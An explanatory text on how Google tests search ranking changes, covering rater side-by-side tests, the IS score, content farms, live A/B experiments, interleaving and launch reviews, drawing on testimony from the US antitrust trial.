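The ties don't affect z, but they do affect how important the result is. With 60 ties, the new version leads by 40 out of 400 queries, or 10 percent. With 6,000 ties, z would still be 2.2, so the evidence of a preference would be just as strong, but the lead would be less than 1 percent and the preference would rarely matter.

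The calculation also assumes that the 400 judgments are independent. If Google had asked five raters about each of 80 queries, and the five always agreed, it would have only 80 independent judgments. With the same proportions, z would fall from 2.2 to about 1.0, which could easily be luck. Extra raters per query help correct careless mistakes, but they can't replace a larger sample of queries.

The 150 losses may be more useful than the z score, because raters explain their choices. If raters complain in 90 of them that an article with this year in its title has last year's information, the engineer can make her rule check the text before moving the page up. She could have seen from the IS score that some queries got worse, but she would have had to work out why herself.

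Side-by-side experiments are fair only if both sides appear as users would see them. The 2020 document about Google's test of Bing without the user's location also covered a side-by-side experiment in which Bing showed maps and listings while Google showed only plain links, which presumably favored Bing. Google could not learn from either method how the two complete pages compared.

### Whether a higher score means a better search engine

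A change can pass both tests and still not help users, because both depend on raters. Nayak testified that Google's search staff long believed "almost as an article of faith" that improving the IS score made Search more helpful. Some years before the trial, they decided to check whether it did.

The study, which became exhibit UPX1082, looked at whether people use Search more when its IS score is higher. Google treated usage as a proxy for helpfulness, reasoning that people who find Search useful will return more often and use it for more tasks. The researchers found a roughly linear relationship, with each additional point of IS associated with about the same change in usage. They also estimated the change in usage associated with losing one IS point, or about two Wikipedias, but Google's lawyers redacted the figure from their presentation.

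Nayak found the result remarkable. He said users don't know that Google has launched a ranking change, but they "subliminally notice that search got better" and search more.

The researchers warned that the relationship might not stay linear outside the range they had tested. If Google made Search much worse, many people might at some point give up on it, and usage would then fall faster than the line predicted. Google therefore can't use the study to estimate the effect of a disastrous launch by multiplying the effect of a small one.

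The effect of very small changes is also somewhat uncertain. If the linear relationship holds for them, a 0.06-point gain should have 6 percent of the effect of a one-point gain, which may be too little for Google to detect. The study gives Google a reason to expect many small gains to add up, but Google can't use it to confirm that any particular gain was real.

Usage is also an imperfect measure of helpfulness. Someone looking for the tax deadline may search three times if they land on the wrong page first, instead of once, so worse results could increase searches at first. Google's finding that usage rose with quality is more convincing because it held despite this effect, but other changes might not follow the same pattern.

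Under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nayak conceded that a high IS score might not translate into actual quality for users, but said that it "seems to", citing the growth experiments. He also acknowledged that individual users may not be satisfied even when the score and overall usage both rise.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta cited a 2020 study as evidence that Google had monopoly power. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the study found that Google could make Search worse without losing revenue. Mehta also noted Google's admission that it changes its product without worrying that users will leave, which he called "something only a firm with monopoly power could do".

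This may be the same study Nayak described. Both examined what would happen if quality fell, and the government had put UPX1082 on its own exhibit list, evidently expecting it to help its case. But Nayak discussed usage, while the judge's finding was about revenue, and Nayak gave no date.

The findings are compatible, whether they come from one study or two. People may search slightly less when results get worse without switching to another search engine. They may also give up mainly on searches that earn Google little or no money. In that case, usage would fall while revenue hardly changed.

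The revenue finding is a reason not to use revenue to judge whether a ranking change improves quality. If people have nowhere better to go, a company can make its product worse without losing revenue. The IS score could then be the only early sign of harm. Usage has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because people who depend on Search will keep using it even when it disappoints them.

### How content farms beat the relevance scores

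In the talk that Bruce Clay summarized, the ranking engineer said that Google's relevance scores kept rising from 2009 to 2011 while the company received many complaints about low-quality pages.

The main cause was content farms, companies that mass-produced cheap articles to attract visitors from search engines. Google engineer HJ Kim recalled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of a call with him, that the farms paid students 50 cents per article and published thousands of articles on each topic. A farm could therefore have an article that matched almost any query on the topic, however specific.

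The relevance scores rewarded this. Suppose someone asks how to treat a burn. A student's article has that question as its title and answers it in a few shallow paragraphs, while a hospital's first-aid guide covers burns in one section. A rater judging only relevance might give the article 80 points and the guide 70. If the rater also judged quality, the article might get 30 and the guide 90. Counting both equally, the article would average 55 and the guide 80, so the better page would win.

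Google had asked the raters how well a page matched the query, and the article did match, so the raters weren't necessarily careless. The engineer concluded that Google had not been measuring what it needed to, and Google developed a quality measure separate from relevance.

Kim says that 17 years before the call, around 2008, he started Google's page quality team to identify authoritative sources. This is slightly earlier than the period the engineer described in his talk, but both men were recalling events from years before. The team may also have existed for some time before Google could measure its work well.

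Google now counts reliability in the IS score, but it also tracks a separate page quality score, with its own yearly goals. The separate score shows when quality falls. If Google used only the combined score, a large enough gain in relevance could make up for a loss in quality, and content farms could succeed again.

According to Kim, page quality is still what people complain about most, and AI has made the problem worse. Publishers no longer have to pay a student even 50 cents for an article, and a fluent AI article can look more trustworthy than the shallow ones content farms used to produce. Raters may need to spend more time checking whether pages are accurate. The content farm episode also suggests that Google should take complaints seriously even when its scores look good, because users may notice problems that no score yet measures.

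### When Google tunes its ranking on ratings

Content farms were outside companies that adapted to Google's ranking. Google also adapts its own ranking to its raters by tuning ranking components on their ratings, a practice Nayak confirmed under oath. According to Oard's slides, Google chooses some of Navboost's settings by trying to maximize the IS ratings of the results. Google first trains RankBrain and DeepRank, two machine-learning systems, on other data, including queries and clicks, and then fine-tunes them on ratings.

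This can raise the score without improving Search in two ways. First, a system can learn to do well on the queries in its training set but not on others. Google can detect this by testing the system on other queries. One of Oard's slides mentions a "training" query set, which suggests that at least Fox's experiment kept some queries separate.

The risk is greater for large neural networks than for simple curves. An internal presentation quoted by Search Engine Land says about a million ratings are more than enough to tune the curves Google uses for most signals. Those curves are too simple to memorize that many ratings, but a large neural network might memorize many of them. Nayak said Google can't train RankBrain on ratings alone, so ratings refine a system that has already learned a great deal from users.

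Second, the system can learn the raters' mistakes, and testing it on new queries won't reveal this. Suppose raters give an average of 5 extra points to any page with the current year in its title, whether or not the page is up to date. If Google tunes its ranking on their ratings and these pages grow from 30 to 50 percent of top results, the IS score will rise by 0.20 × 5 = 1 point. By Nayak's yardstick, that increase is twice the value of Wikipedia, even though users have gained nothing.

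Engineers can cause the same problem without training a model. Nayak said in a deposition that his staff often study queries with low IS scores to find out what Search is missing. This is a sensible way to find ideas, but if raters gave a good result a low rating, an engineer may change something that already worked.

Oard believed that this "teaching to the test" had inflated the 3.9-point lead over Bing that Fox measured, but his slides don't include an estimate of how much.

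Nayak had confirmed that Google tunes on ratings, so Google could hardly deny it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google's lawyer instead challenged Oard on how much the alleged measurement errors mattered. Oard admitted under cross-examination that he hadn't calculated how much one of them, the missing location data for Bing, would change the gap. He also agreed that rater experiments are valuable and complement live ones. Fox had written that Google had solved its earlier problems with collecting Bing's pages, but Oard thought this referred to a different problem.

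These answers weaken the claim that Google's lead was badly inflated, but they don't remove the risk for Google's own launches. Nayak's best defense is the study that linked IS to usage. If higher scores generally lead people to use Search more, Google's systems can't be learning mostly the wrong things from ratings. Tuning on ratings is also reasonable wherever raters want the same things as users.

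The study's finding may not hold as the systems get better at pleasing raters. An internal presentation about BERT, the language model behind DeepRank, warned that "rapid progress is straining evaluation" and that results that do very well on Google's metrics "may not impress users". Raters have only a few minutes to understand a topic that users may have years of experience with. Once a ranking system does well on almost everything a rater can check in that time, further gains in the score are more likely to come from what the rater fails to notice.

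Google's staff seem to understand this. A 2021 document quoted by Oard calls IS4, a version of the IS score, "an approximation of user utility" and tells staff to look for real value to users as well. For the current-year rule, tax experts could check a sample of the pages it moves up. If the IS score rises but the experts find more wrong deadlines, the titles have probably misled the raters.

Another option is to see how users react. When the judge asked how a live comparison could work, Oard suggested giving one in 20 users a version of Google trained with less data, then checking whether they left pages sooner or abandoned the search engine. This would avoid the raters' mistakes. But Google also trains its ranking on clicks, so a system can score well on a click-based test partly by learning users' bad habits.

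## Testing a change on live traffic

Oard's proposal was a large version of a test that Google already runs thousands of times a year. In a live experiment, the people who see the results are the ones who needed them, so nobody has to guess what they wanted. But they rarely tell Google whether they found it, so Google has to infer that from their behavior. Because most changes are small, it has to observe many people.

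### How Google divides its users

Suppose Google applies the current-year rule for a random 0.1 percent of users and uses another random 0.1 percent as the control group. The two groups will contain nearly the same mix of accountants, students and people with slow phones, and both will face the same tax deadline. If their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the rule is almost certainly the reason. If Google compared this week with last week instead, the approaching deadline could cause the difference.

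Starting with so few people limits the damage from a bad change. Google was handling more than a billion searches a day when Chapman interviewed Huffman for *Google hones search edge to stay sharp* (2011), so 0.1 percent of users would make about a million searches a day. If the rule affects 3 percent of searches and a bug ruins all of those, 30,000 searches go wrong each day, compared with 30 million if every user had the change. Huffman also said Google had filters to keep terrible changes from reaching users at all.

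Google can show the change to more people once the first figures look safe. In 2016, Mueller spoke of "1% launches", according to Search Engine Roundtable. He also said Google doesn't test changes on a fixed set of websites, because always using the same sites would skew the results.

Google's public page describes testing changes on a percentage of people, while Huffman wrote in 2008 of testing on small fractions of queries. Google may well do both, but assigning people rather than queries has a clear advantage. Someone who can't find the tax deadline may search three times in a row. If Google assigned each search separately, they might get the rule on the first search and the old ranking on the second, and nobody could tell which version caused the third. Google also couldn't see whether people who had the rule came back more often the following week.

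Assigning people isn't perfect either. If Google recognizes people only by their browsers, someone with a phone and a laptop may be in both groups. This makes the groups more alike, so the rule's effect looks smaller than it is.

Google also has to fit many experiments into one population of users. About 800 were active in June 2025. If each had its own 0.1 percent of users, together they would take up 80 percent, and separate control groups of the same size would bring the total to 160 percent. Google could share control groups, but many experiments need far more than 0.1 percent of users.

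*Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) describes how Google lets experiments share users. Google groups adjustable settings into layers and assigns users at random, separately in each layer. A user can be in only one experiment per layer, but in several layers at once. If two rules both move pages up because of their titles, Google can put them in the same layer so that nobody gets both. An experiment with the color of links can go in another layer. The new color will then reach the same share of people with the current-year rule as without it, so it won't distort the comparison.

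Microsoft tested its search engine in a similar way. On a typical day in 2013, it was running more than 250 experiments, and almost every user was in about 15 of them, according to Bing (2013).

This works as long as experiments in different layers don't affect each other. Suppose one experiment shortens long titles on the results page, which often cuts off the year. If 1 percent of users have short titles and 1 percent have the current-year rule, only one user in 10,000 has both, so the rule's measured effect comes almost entirely from people who can see the year. If Google launches both changes, every user gets a combination that Google tested on almost no one. This may be one reason Google so often has to roll experiments back because they interact badly. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes overlapping tests as an increasing challenge for online experiments.

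### What clicks and searches can reveal

Google tracks what it calls "a very long list of metrics", including clicks, number of queries, abandonment and time to click. A slide from the antitrust trial, apparently from 2016, also lists "position weighted long clicks", according to Search Engine Land. A long click usually means a click after which the user stays on the page for a while instead of going straight back to the results.

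An increase in any of these can be good or bad news:

| Measure | An increase may be good if | An increase may be bad if |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per query | More of the results look useful | The first page people opened didn't help, or its title misled them |
| Number of queries | People trust Search with more tasks | People have to rephrase their query |
| Abandonment | The answer was on the results page | Nothing seemed worth clicking |
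| Time to click | People are reading useful extracts | People can't find a promising result |
| Position-weighted long clicks | A good page is near the top | A convincing but wrong page is near the top |

Long clicks are probably the best of the five, because they exclude people who open a page and leave at once. The weighting presumably gives more credit for a long click near the top of the list. Google doesn't appear to have published the formula, but if it used the same weights as IS4@5, a long click on the first result would count as 1 and one on the fourth as 0.25.

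Even so, the measure can easily favor the wrong page. Someone who opens the relabeled old article may have to read for two minutes to find the deadline, and then believe it, which would count as a long click. The tax office's page has the date at the top, so another user might read it in five seconds and go back to search for something else, and that short visit could look like a failure.

According to the same slide, Google's evaluation team had also started using "attention," which probably means signs of what people look at on the results page, such as where they stop scrolling. These signs would help Google distinguish someone who read an answer and left from someone who found nothing. Google needs them more now, because a user who reads an AI Overview may have no reason to click.

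Checking many measures carries the same risk as trying many versions of a rule, because some will look better or worse by luck. The engineer should therefore say before the experiment which measure the rule is supposed to improve. She can still check the others for harm, but she should repeat the experiment before believing a surprising result.

### How many searches a test needs

Suppose people abandon 20 percent of queries, and the engineer wants to be able to detect a fall to 19.8 percent. A common rule of thumb gives the number of queries needed in each group:

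n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the current rate and d is the difference she wants to detect. The 16 gives her about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, if she accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. For this test:

n = 16 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.002² = 640,000 queries per group

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many queries, because the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Live experiments can therefore need a lot of traffic even when the result seems simple.

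The calculation assumes the change affects every query, but most changes affect only a few. Suppose a change affects 1 percent of queries and lowers abandonment on those from 20 to 19.8 percent. If the engineer counts only affected queries, she still needs 640,000 of them in each group, so each group has to make 64 million queries.

If she counts every query, the other 99 percent dilute the effect. Overall abandonment falls by only 0.002 percentage points, a hundredth of the original difference, so she needs 10,000 times as many queries:

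n = 16 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.00002² = 6.4 billion queries per group

With a million queries a day in each group, the first test would take 64 days and the second more than 17 years. Raising each group to 1 percent of users would shorten the first to about a week, but the second would still take almost two years. The current-year rule affects 3 percent of queries, so each group would need about 21 million queries, which would take two days to collect at 1 percent of users.

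To count only the queries a change affects, Google has to identify them in the control group too, where users never see the new ranking. It can run the new rule in the background there and record whether the results would have changed. The engineer can then compare the same kinds of searches in both groups.

This comparison can still mislead if the rule changes how often people search. Suppose the rule gives many people the right tax deadline on their first try. They no longer make a second and third search, so those easy successes disappear from the rule's group but stay in the control group. The remaining queries in the rule's group may be harder on average, so a successful rule could appear to increase abandonment. Comparing the share of people who eventually found a page they stayed on would avoid some of this bias.

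Google's assignment of people also means that 640,000 queries may not be enough. Queries from the same person are no more independent than several raters' judgments of the same query. If each person makes m queries, and r is the correlation between queries from the same person, the number needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten queries per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each group needs about 1.2 million queries. The factor is smaller for a narrow change, because most people make only one or two of the queries it affects.

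### Mixing two rankings into one list

Interleaving avoids much of this problem by letting the same person choose between the two rankings. Suppose six pages match a query, and the current system ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F. Only D has this year in its title, so the current-year rule moves it up three places, and the new ranking is D, A, B, C, E, F.

One common method works like two captains picking teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranking picks first, and each ranking then adds its highest page that isn't already on the list. If the new ranking wins the first toss, the current ranking wins the second and the new ranking wins the third, the user sees this list:

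| Position | Page | Picked by |
|---|---|---|
| First | D | New ranking |
| Second | A | Current ranking |
| Third | B | Current ranking |
| Fourth | C | New ranking |
| Fifth | E | New ranking |
| Sixth | F | Current ranking |

The user sees an ordinary results page. A click on D gives the new ranking a point, and a click on A gives the current ranking one. A click on C also gives the new ranking a point, even though the current ranking places C higher. But if the second toss had gone the other way, the current ranking would have picked C, so these points cancel out over many searches.

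The comparison now comes down to A and D, the two pages the rankings disagree about most. The current ranking always picks A and the new one always picks D. Each page comes first in half of the searches, which matters because people tend to click whatever is at the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked people's eyes as they searched and compared their clicks with human judgments of the results. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased", so it is difficult to treat a click as a rating of the page. But the preferences they inferred by comparing clicked results with others were reasonably accurate on average.

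Suppose the new ranking wins 5,200 searches and the current one wins 4,800. The same calculation as for side-by-side experiments gives:

z = (5,200 − 4,800) / √10,000 = 4.0

That would be very strong evidence that users clicked more of the new ranking's pages, from just 10,000 searches that produced a winner.

*Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) explains part of this advantage. Interleaving makes fewer errors than an ordinary live experiment when people stop looking once they find something relevant. For example, everyone who searches might want the same page, which one ranking puts first and the other second. In an ordinary experiment, both groups would click only that page, once per query, so counting clicks would reveal no difference. In an interleaved list, the better ranking would always contribute that page and get credit for every click. An ordinary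 experiment could detect the difference by measuring click positions or time, but differences between the two groups of people could also affect those measurements.

According to *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020), interleaving can be up to 100 times as efficient as an ordinary live experiment. Filip Radlinski, Thorsten Joachims and a colleague tested its accuracy in 2008 on a search engine for scientific papers. They deliberately made the ranking worse and checked which measures detected the change. Interleaving identified the better ranking much more reliably than measures such as abandonment and time to click. This was a good test because the researchers knew in advance which ranking should win, but scientists looking for papers may click more carefully than most people do.

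*Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) later combined the evidence and added data from large commercial search engines. Online shops have since reported similar savings. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports that, in ten experiments on Amazon's product search, its method was 60 times as sensitive as ordinary live experiments and its results correlated closely with those of the ordinary experiments.

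*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) compares interleaving with ordinary experiments in 29 pairs of tests. Interleaving was about 50 times as fast, and it agreed with the ordinary experiment about which ranking was better 82 percent of the time. Some disagreement is expected because neither test is certain to find the better ranking. If each picked the better ranking 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, they would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. The Airbnb figure is therefore compatible with two good tests that measure the same thing, although it doesn't prove that they do.

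Some of the disagreements have another cause. The Airbnb researchers found that interleaving works less well when a ranking is designed to produce a good set of results rather than a good order. For example, if Google mixes the varied list for [olympics] from the previous section with a list of five medal tables, the combined list has too many medal tables, and users never see the variety that made the first list better.

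Interleaving also can't measure whether a change makes people use Search more, slows down the results page or causes people to give up, because everyone gets the same mixed list. Measuring those effects requires two separate groups. Interleaving is best for finding out which of two rankings has the more attractive pages, and an ordinary live experiment can then check what happens when people get the winning ranking on its own.

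The method is so sensitive that a company may be tempted to skip earlier tests. *Interleaved online testing in large scale systems*, which covers 75 experiments at Amazon, recommends relying less on offline evaluation and testing more ideas directly on users. This makes sense for a shop, which can see whether people buy what they click, but Google usually can't see what happens after a click, such as whether someone filed their taxes on time. In the six-page example, if D is the relabeled old article and A is the tax office's page, interleaving might only show that people like titles with the current year.

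### When worse results look better

Nayak gave the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia an example of this problem. He said Google has noticed that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When Google makes a small improvement in page quality, its live experiments tend to show slightly worse results. He believes quality is beneficial in the long term.

Suppose Google moves a clickbait article from first place to fourth. Some people will scroll down and click it anyway, but they will take longer to do so, and with the weights used earlier, a long click on the article will now earn 0.25 points instead of 1. Others will see nothing as enticing and leave without clicking, so abandonment will rise. By these measures, the change will have made Search worse, even if nobody who clicked the article learned anything from it.

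Playing down clicks helped Google's case in court, but its staff had also done so in private. In an internal presentation quoted by Search Engine Land, they warned that showing people what they want to click is not the ultimate goal of ranking. Among other things, doing so would promote clickbait and pornography and push official pages down. The current-year rule could also push official pages down, since the tax office may not put the year in its page's title.

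Clicks are particularly weak evidence for rare queries. Nayak said these get few clicks, if any, so random clicks have a large effect. Google can combine data from thousands of rare queries to see whether a change helps them on average, but it usually can't tell which of them improved. Raters can examine a single rare query in detail if they understand it.

A small live experiment can also miss how a change affects later rankings through the clicks it produces. Navboost relies on past clicks, and Nayak acknowledged that old pages tend to accumulate more clicks than fresh ones. During an experiment on 0.1 percent of users, nearly all clicks still come from people who see the old ranking, so the change has little effect on the click data until it launches. If the current-year rule puts relabeled articles in front of everyone, the articles could collect enough clicks to stay near the top even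 after Google withdraws the rule.

The best-known case of bad results improving the metrics in a live experiment comes from Bing. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug that had shown one group of users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. These users searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and clicked more ads because the ordinary results were so bad.

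If Microsoft had judged the experiment by those two figures, it would have concluded that it should make its search engine worse. The number of queries is misleading because it combines how often people come back with how many queries they need each time. Suppose a typical user visits 10 times a month and makes 3 queries per visit, or 30 in total. With the bug, the user visits 9.5 times and makes 3.6 queries per visit, or about 34 in total. Total queries rise by 14 percent because the user needs more attempts per visit, even though they visit less often.

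Kohavi's team therefore recommended looking for more visits per user, which should follow when people are satisfied, and fewer queries per visit. Visits are a better sign of satisfaction, but they change slowly, and a small improvement in ranking may not affect them enough to measure. Google's public list includes only "how many queries were done", so it isn't clear whether Google measures visits per user and queries per visit separately.

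Google says it avoids the other mistake, which is to treat higher revenue as a sign that a change is good. In 2011, Huffman told Chapman that revenue had never come up in the weekly meetings where his team decided on ranking changes, and that they didn't look at the revenue figures. He was defending Google against the accusation that it manipulated results for profit, so his claim isn't independent evidence. If it was true, though, nobody at those meetings could have approved a change because it raised revenue by 30 percent.

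Some harm takes longer to appear than most experiments last. Someone who clicks a relabeled article for the first time doesn't yet know that the year in the title means nothing. After being misled several times, they may ignore such titles or trust Search less. An experiment that ends after two weeks would record the clicks but miss these later effects.

In 2015, Google researchers published a way to measure this kind of learning with ads. They showed two groups different ads for a period and then showed both the same ads. If people who had seen worse ads still clicked less often, they had learned to ignore ads, which the researchers called ads blindness. People who had seen better ads learned to pay more attention to ads. According to Google Research, the findings led Google to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages and suggested that showing fewer ads can be neutral or even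 good for business in the long run.

The researchers say the method can be used for more than ads. To test the current-year rule this way, Google could keep it on for one group and off for another for three months, then switch both groups to the old ranking. If the people who had the rule then skip pages with the year in the title more often than the other group does, they have learned to distrust the year.

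This would probably be harder than it was with ads, which appear on many results pages. The current-year rule affects 3 percent of searches, so a person who makes 100 searches a month would encounter it about three times. People would learn slowly, and many would replace their phone or clear their browser data before the experiment ended. Google also can't wait months for each of nearly 5,000 launches a year. It could reserve long experiments for changes that make results more tempting to click, since their early figures are the most likely to be misleading.

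### How often raters and users agree

Google doesn't appear to have published how often its rater tests and live experiments agree, and research on other search engines gives only a partial answer. The rate matters because Google could save money by using only one method if the two always agreed, whereas rare agreement would mean that at least one was measuring the wrong thing.

In the eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues, preferences inferred from clicks matched human judgments reasonably well. This is encouraging, but the study concerned individual results. Two rankings can differ in hundreds of places, and a launch decision depends on the combined effect of all those differences. Chapelle and colleagues also looked at entire rankings, but most of their evidence is more than a decade old, when results pages contained far fewer answers that people could read without clicking.

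Both methods in the newer Airbnb comparison rely on live users, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that a careful rater would agree too. If people book an apartment because of a misleading photo, both methods will count the booking as a success.

It is easier to predict where raters and users will disagree than how often. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* says offline methods work well for judging whether a page is on topic, but account less well for a person's situation, earlier searches and quickly changing needs. A live experiment should therefore be better for testing a change that uses someone's location or finds breaking news. Raters should be better at judging whether pages are trustworthy, which users often can't tell from a title. Raters and users should usually agree about an ordinary change that ranks more relevant pages higher.

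Huffman's team planned to use clicks and raters to catch different problems. In Huffman's example, Google wanted to show related searches for more queries in several countries. The team planned to measure how often users in each country clicked the suggestions in each position, and to have raters judge whether every suggestion was appropriate, useful and relevant. Raters could object to an offensive suggestion even if users clicked it out of curiosity, and Google could see from the click rates when raters had approved suggestions that nobody wanted.

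Even Google may find it hard to calculate how often rater tests and live experiments agree, because most proposed changes never reach a live experiment. In 2023 it ran about 43 times as many search quality tests with raters as live experiments. If 80 of 100 changes that did well with raters also did well with users, Google could call this 80 percent agreement, but it wouldn't know how many of the changes that raters disliked would have pleased users. To find out, it would have to run live experiments on a random sample of harmless changes that raters had disliked. Changes that favor fresh pages would be good candidates, since Google already knows that raters undervalue them.

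## The launch review, and what to do when the evidence conflicts

When raters prefer the new results but users click them less, Google decides in the launch review whether to launch the change. According to Google, experienced engineers, search analysts and data scientists go through the results of all the experiments, and legal and privacy experts also take part. Google doesn't explain what the legal and privacy experts look for, but they might ask, for example, whether a change uses people's location or whether a company that loses traffic could sue.

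### What the reviewers see

Reviewers rely on the launch report that an analyst writes about each change. Google keeps these reports confidential, but parts of some have come out through lawsuits and investigations. US Federal Trade Commission staff who were investigating Google quoted a 2007 report in an internal memo (FTC staff, 2012). It covered a change that moved price-comparison sites down in the results. The analyst predicted declines of 8 to 20 percent for the large sites on results pages, presumably in how often they appeared. In 2009, another analyst warned that a similar change would probably affect traffic to these sites and pointed reviewers to detailed estimates, so reviewers could know which companies their decision would hurt.

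You can't tell from an average score why results got better or worse, so launch reports also include individual queries. Nayak showed the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia an example from the report on DeepRank, [can you get medicine for someone pharmacy]. The old system returned a good page about filling prescriptions, but didn't account for the person wanting to collect medicine for somebody else. With DeepRank, Google returned a page from the U.S. health department on whether a friend or relative can pick up a patient's prescription.

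An analyst who wants a change to launch can easily pick examples that make it look good, so reviewers should also look at the queries whose scores fell the most and at some chosen at random.

Reviewers also need to know what caused a bad result. Nayak said that in his early years at Google, engineers wrote ranking formulas by hand so that they could trace a failure to its cause. Since 2015, Google has relied much more on machine learning, but it treats the output of its large models as signals within a system that engineers still understand. If a poor page moves up, a reviewer can at least look for the signal responsible.

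The footage Google published of its December 2011 meeting is about spelling correction, which few people outside the company had reason to dispute. The footage is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers handle a change that could put a competitor out of business.

### Approving a change that makes no difference

In 2017, Google decided to cut Navboost's click records from 18 months to 13, which doesn't quite fit its promise to launch only changes that help people. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that there was "no meaningful change in search quality". Google approved the cut because about a third less data would be faster to process.

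Users may still have gained indirectly. Nayak said that each extra piece of data adds less than the one before, while more data makes models slower to build and limits how many experiments engineers can run. Thirteen months is also just enough to cover a full year of clicks, so Google would still have last spring's clicks when people search for this spring's tax deadline.

Failing to detect a change from such a launch doesn't show that there was none. Suppose Google would accept a loss of at most 0.05 IS points in exchange for faster processing. In a large test, the score falls by 0.01 points, with a margin of error of 0.03. The true loss is unlikely to exceed 0.04 points, so Google can approve the change.

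In a smaller test, the score also falls by 0.01 points, but the margin of error is 0.12, so the loss could be as large as 0.13 points. That is more than a quarter of what Google would lose by removing Wikipedia. Neither test found a statistically significant change, but only the large one is a good reason to launch.

Small losses can also add up without reviewers noticing a problem in any single launch. Ten launches that each lower the score by 0.04 points would together lower it by 0.4. Google could catch this by occasionally comparing the current system with a copy from a year earlier. For Navboost, it should also have checked rare queries separately, since a query with only a few clicks could lose most of them when Google drops five months of records.

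Nayak's account helped Google in court, because it suggested that a search engine can work well enough with less user data. The launch report was confidential, so the public can't check how large a loss the test could have missed. But Google made the cut three years before the government sued, so it probably didn't do it to win the case.

### When raters and users disagree

Imagine that an engineer wants to demote clickbait. She writes a rule that moves a page down three places if its title withholds the main fact to make people click, such as "Doctors were stunned by what this man ate". Raters like the new results, but users click less, as Nayak's testimony about clickbait would lead her to expect. Other versions of her rule could produce any of the other combinations:

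| Raters | Users | Likely causes | Next check | Defensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like it | Click more | The rule works, or the same thing misleads both groups | Ask experts to check some of the pages | Launch unless they find serious errors |
| Like it | Click less | Clickbait lost clicks, or the rule buried useful pages | Find out which pages lost clicks and what users did next | Launch if the losses are mostly clickbait |
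| Dislike it | Click more | The rule favors tempting pages, or raters missed something | Read raters' comments and get better-informed ratings | Refuse if the pages are misleading, otherwise retest |
| Dislike it | Click less | The idea is bad, or the code has a bug | Look for a bug | Refuse |

The engineer's rule is in the second row. To find out why clicks fell, she looks at 1,000 affected searches in each group:

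| What the user did | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a clickbait page | 300 | 120 |
| Clicked another page | 500 | 650 |
| Clicked nothing | 200 | 230 |

Clicks fell from 800 to 770, and abandonment rose from 20 to 23 percent. But clickbait lost 180 clicks, and 150 of them went to other pages.

That leaves 30 more people who clicked nothing. The rule did little harm if they lost interest once the tempting title was gone, but it may have buried what they needed if they rephrased their query a minute later. For example, the tax office's own page could be titled "What happens if you miss the tax deadline?", which also withholds the answer. Reviewers should look at some of these searches, and the engineer may need to exempt official websites.

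Before looking at these searches, the reviewers should agree on a result that would make them reject the rule, such as an increase of more than one percentage point in rephrased queries. Otherwise, they can explain away any fall in clicks by saying that users like clickbait. After the launch, Google could keep the old ranking for a small group of users for several months. If the rule improved Search, people with the new ranking should eventually use Search at least as much as that group, given the link Google found between its IS score and usage.

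The third combination might occur if the engineer exempted breaking news. In the first hour after an earthquake, the best article available may be titled "What we know about the earthquake". Users click it, but raters who see it later may mark it down, as with [nice pictures]. Google could ask people to rate such results on the same day, or tell raters what was known at the time. If raters still find the titles misleading, Google should refuse the exemption, however many clicks it gains.

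Raters and users can both favor a bad change. The current-year rule could easily do well with both, since relabeled articles can fool either group. Google could have experts check at least the changes that affect medical or financial queries.

If both results are bad, the engineer should check her code for a flaw, such as treating every question as clickbait. After fixing it, she needs to test the code again on new queries.

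In 2008, Google had conflicting evidence about where to place a box of listings from Google Product Search, its own shopping service. According to a document quoted by FTC staff, "raters say it goes at the top but clicks metrics suggest middle". That July, Google made three changes that lowered many of the boxes. One change moved about 51 percent of the boxes at the top to the middle of the page.

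Siding with users was reasonable here. Low clicks on a product box are harder to excuse than low clicks on a result that is trustworthy but not tempting, and Google's search quality team had recognized that the listings were often poor. Some people may have seen the price and not needed to click, but Google could have tested for that.

The decision was also good for revenue. Google's advertising team had complained that photos and prices in the boxes drew attention away from ads, and Google estimated that putting the boxes at the top cost it $154 million a year. FTC staff wrote that Google was responding to both concerns. This is hard to reconcile with Huffman's 2011 statement that revenue had never come up in the weekly meetings on ranking changes. He may not have counted product boxes as ranking, or people may have discussed the money elsewhere. But keeping revenue figures out of the meeting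 offers little protection if other people use them to decide which changes the reviewers see.

Pressure also came from the other side. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, "threatened to come to quality launch review" to defend the product box's place at the top, according to a 2009 document. FTC staff described the demotions as short-lived.

### What judgment adds to a fixed rule

Google could instead launch every change that raises the IS score without increasing abandonment. This rule would be quick and consistent, but under it Google would reject the clickbait demotion, which increased abandonment, and the Navboost cut, which didn't raise the score. Google would probably approve the current-year rule. It could add exceptions for all three, but someone would have to anticipate each one.

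Judgment is especially useful when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google shows information about helplines when a query suggests someone is suicidal. Google doubled the number of these queries it identified in seven languages when it began using a language model called MUM. The system also has to exclude queries that only look like cries for help. Nayak's example was [Suicide Girls], which he said is a band.

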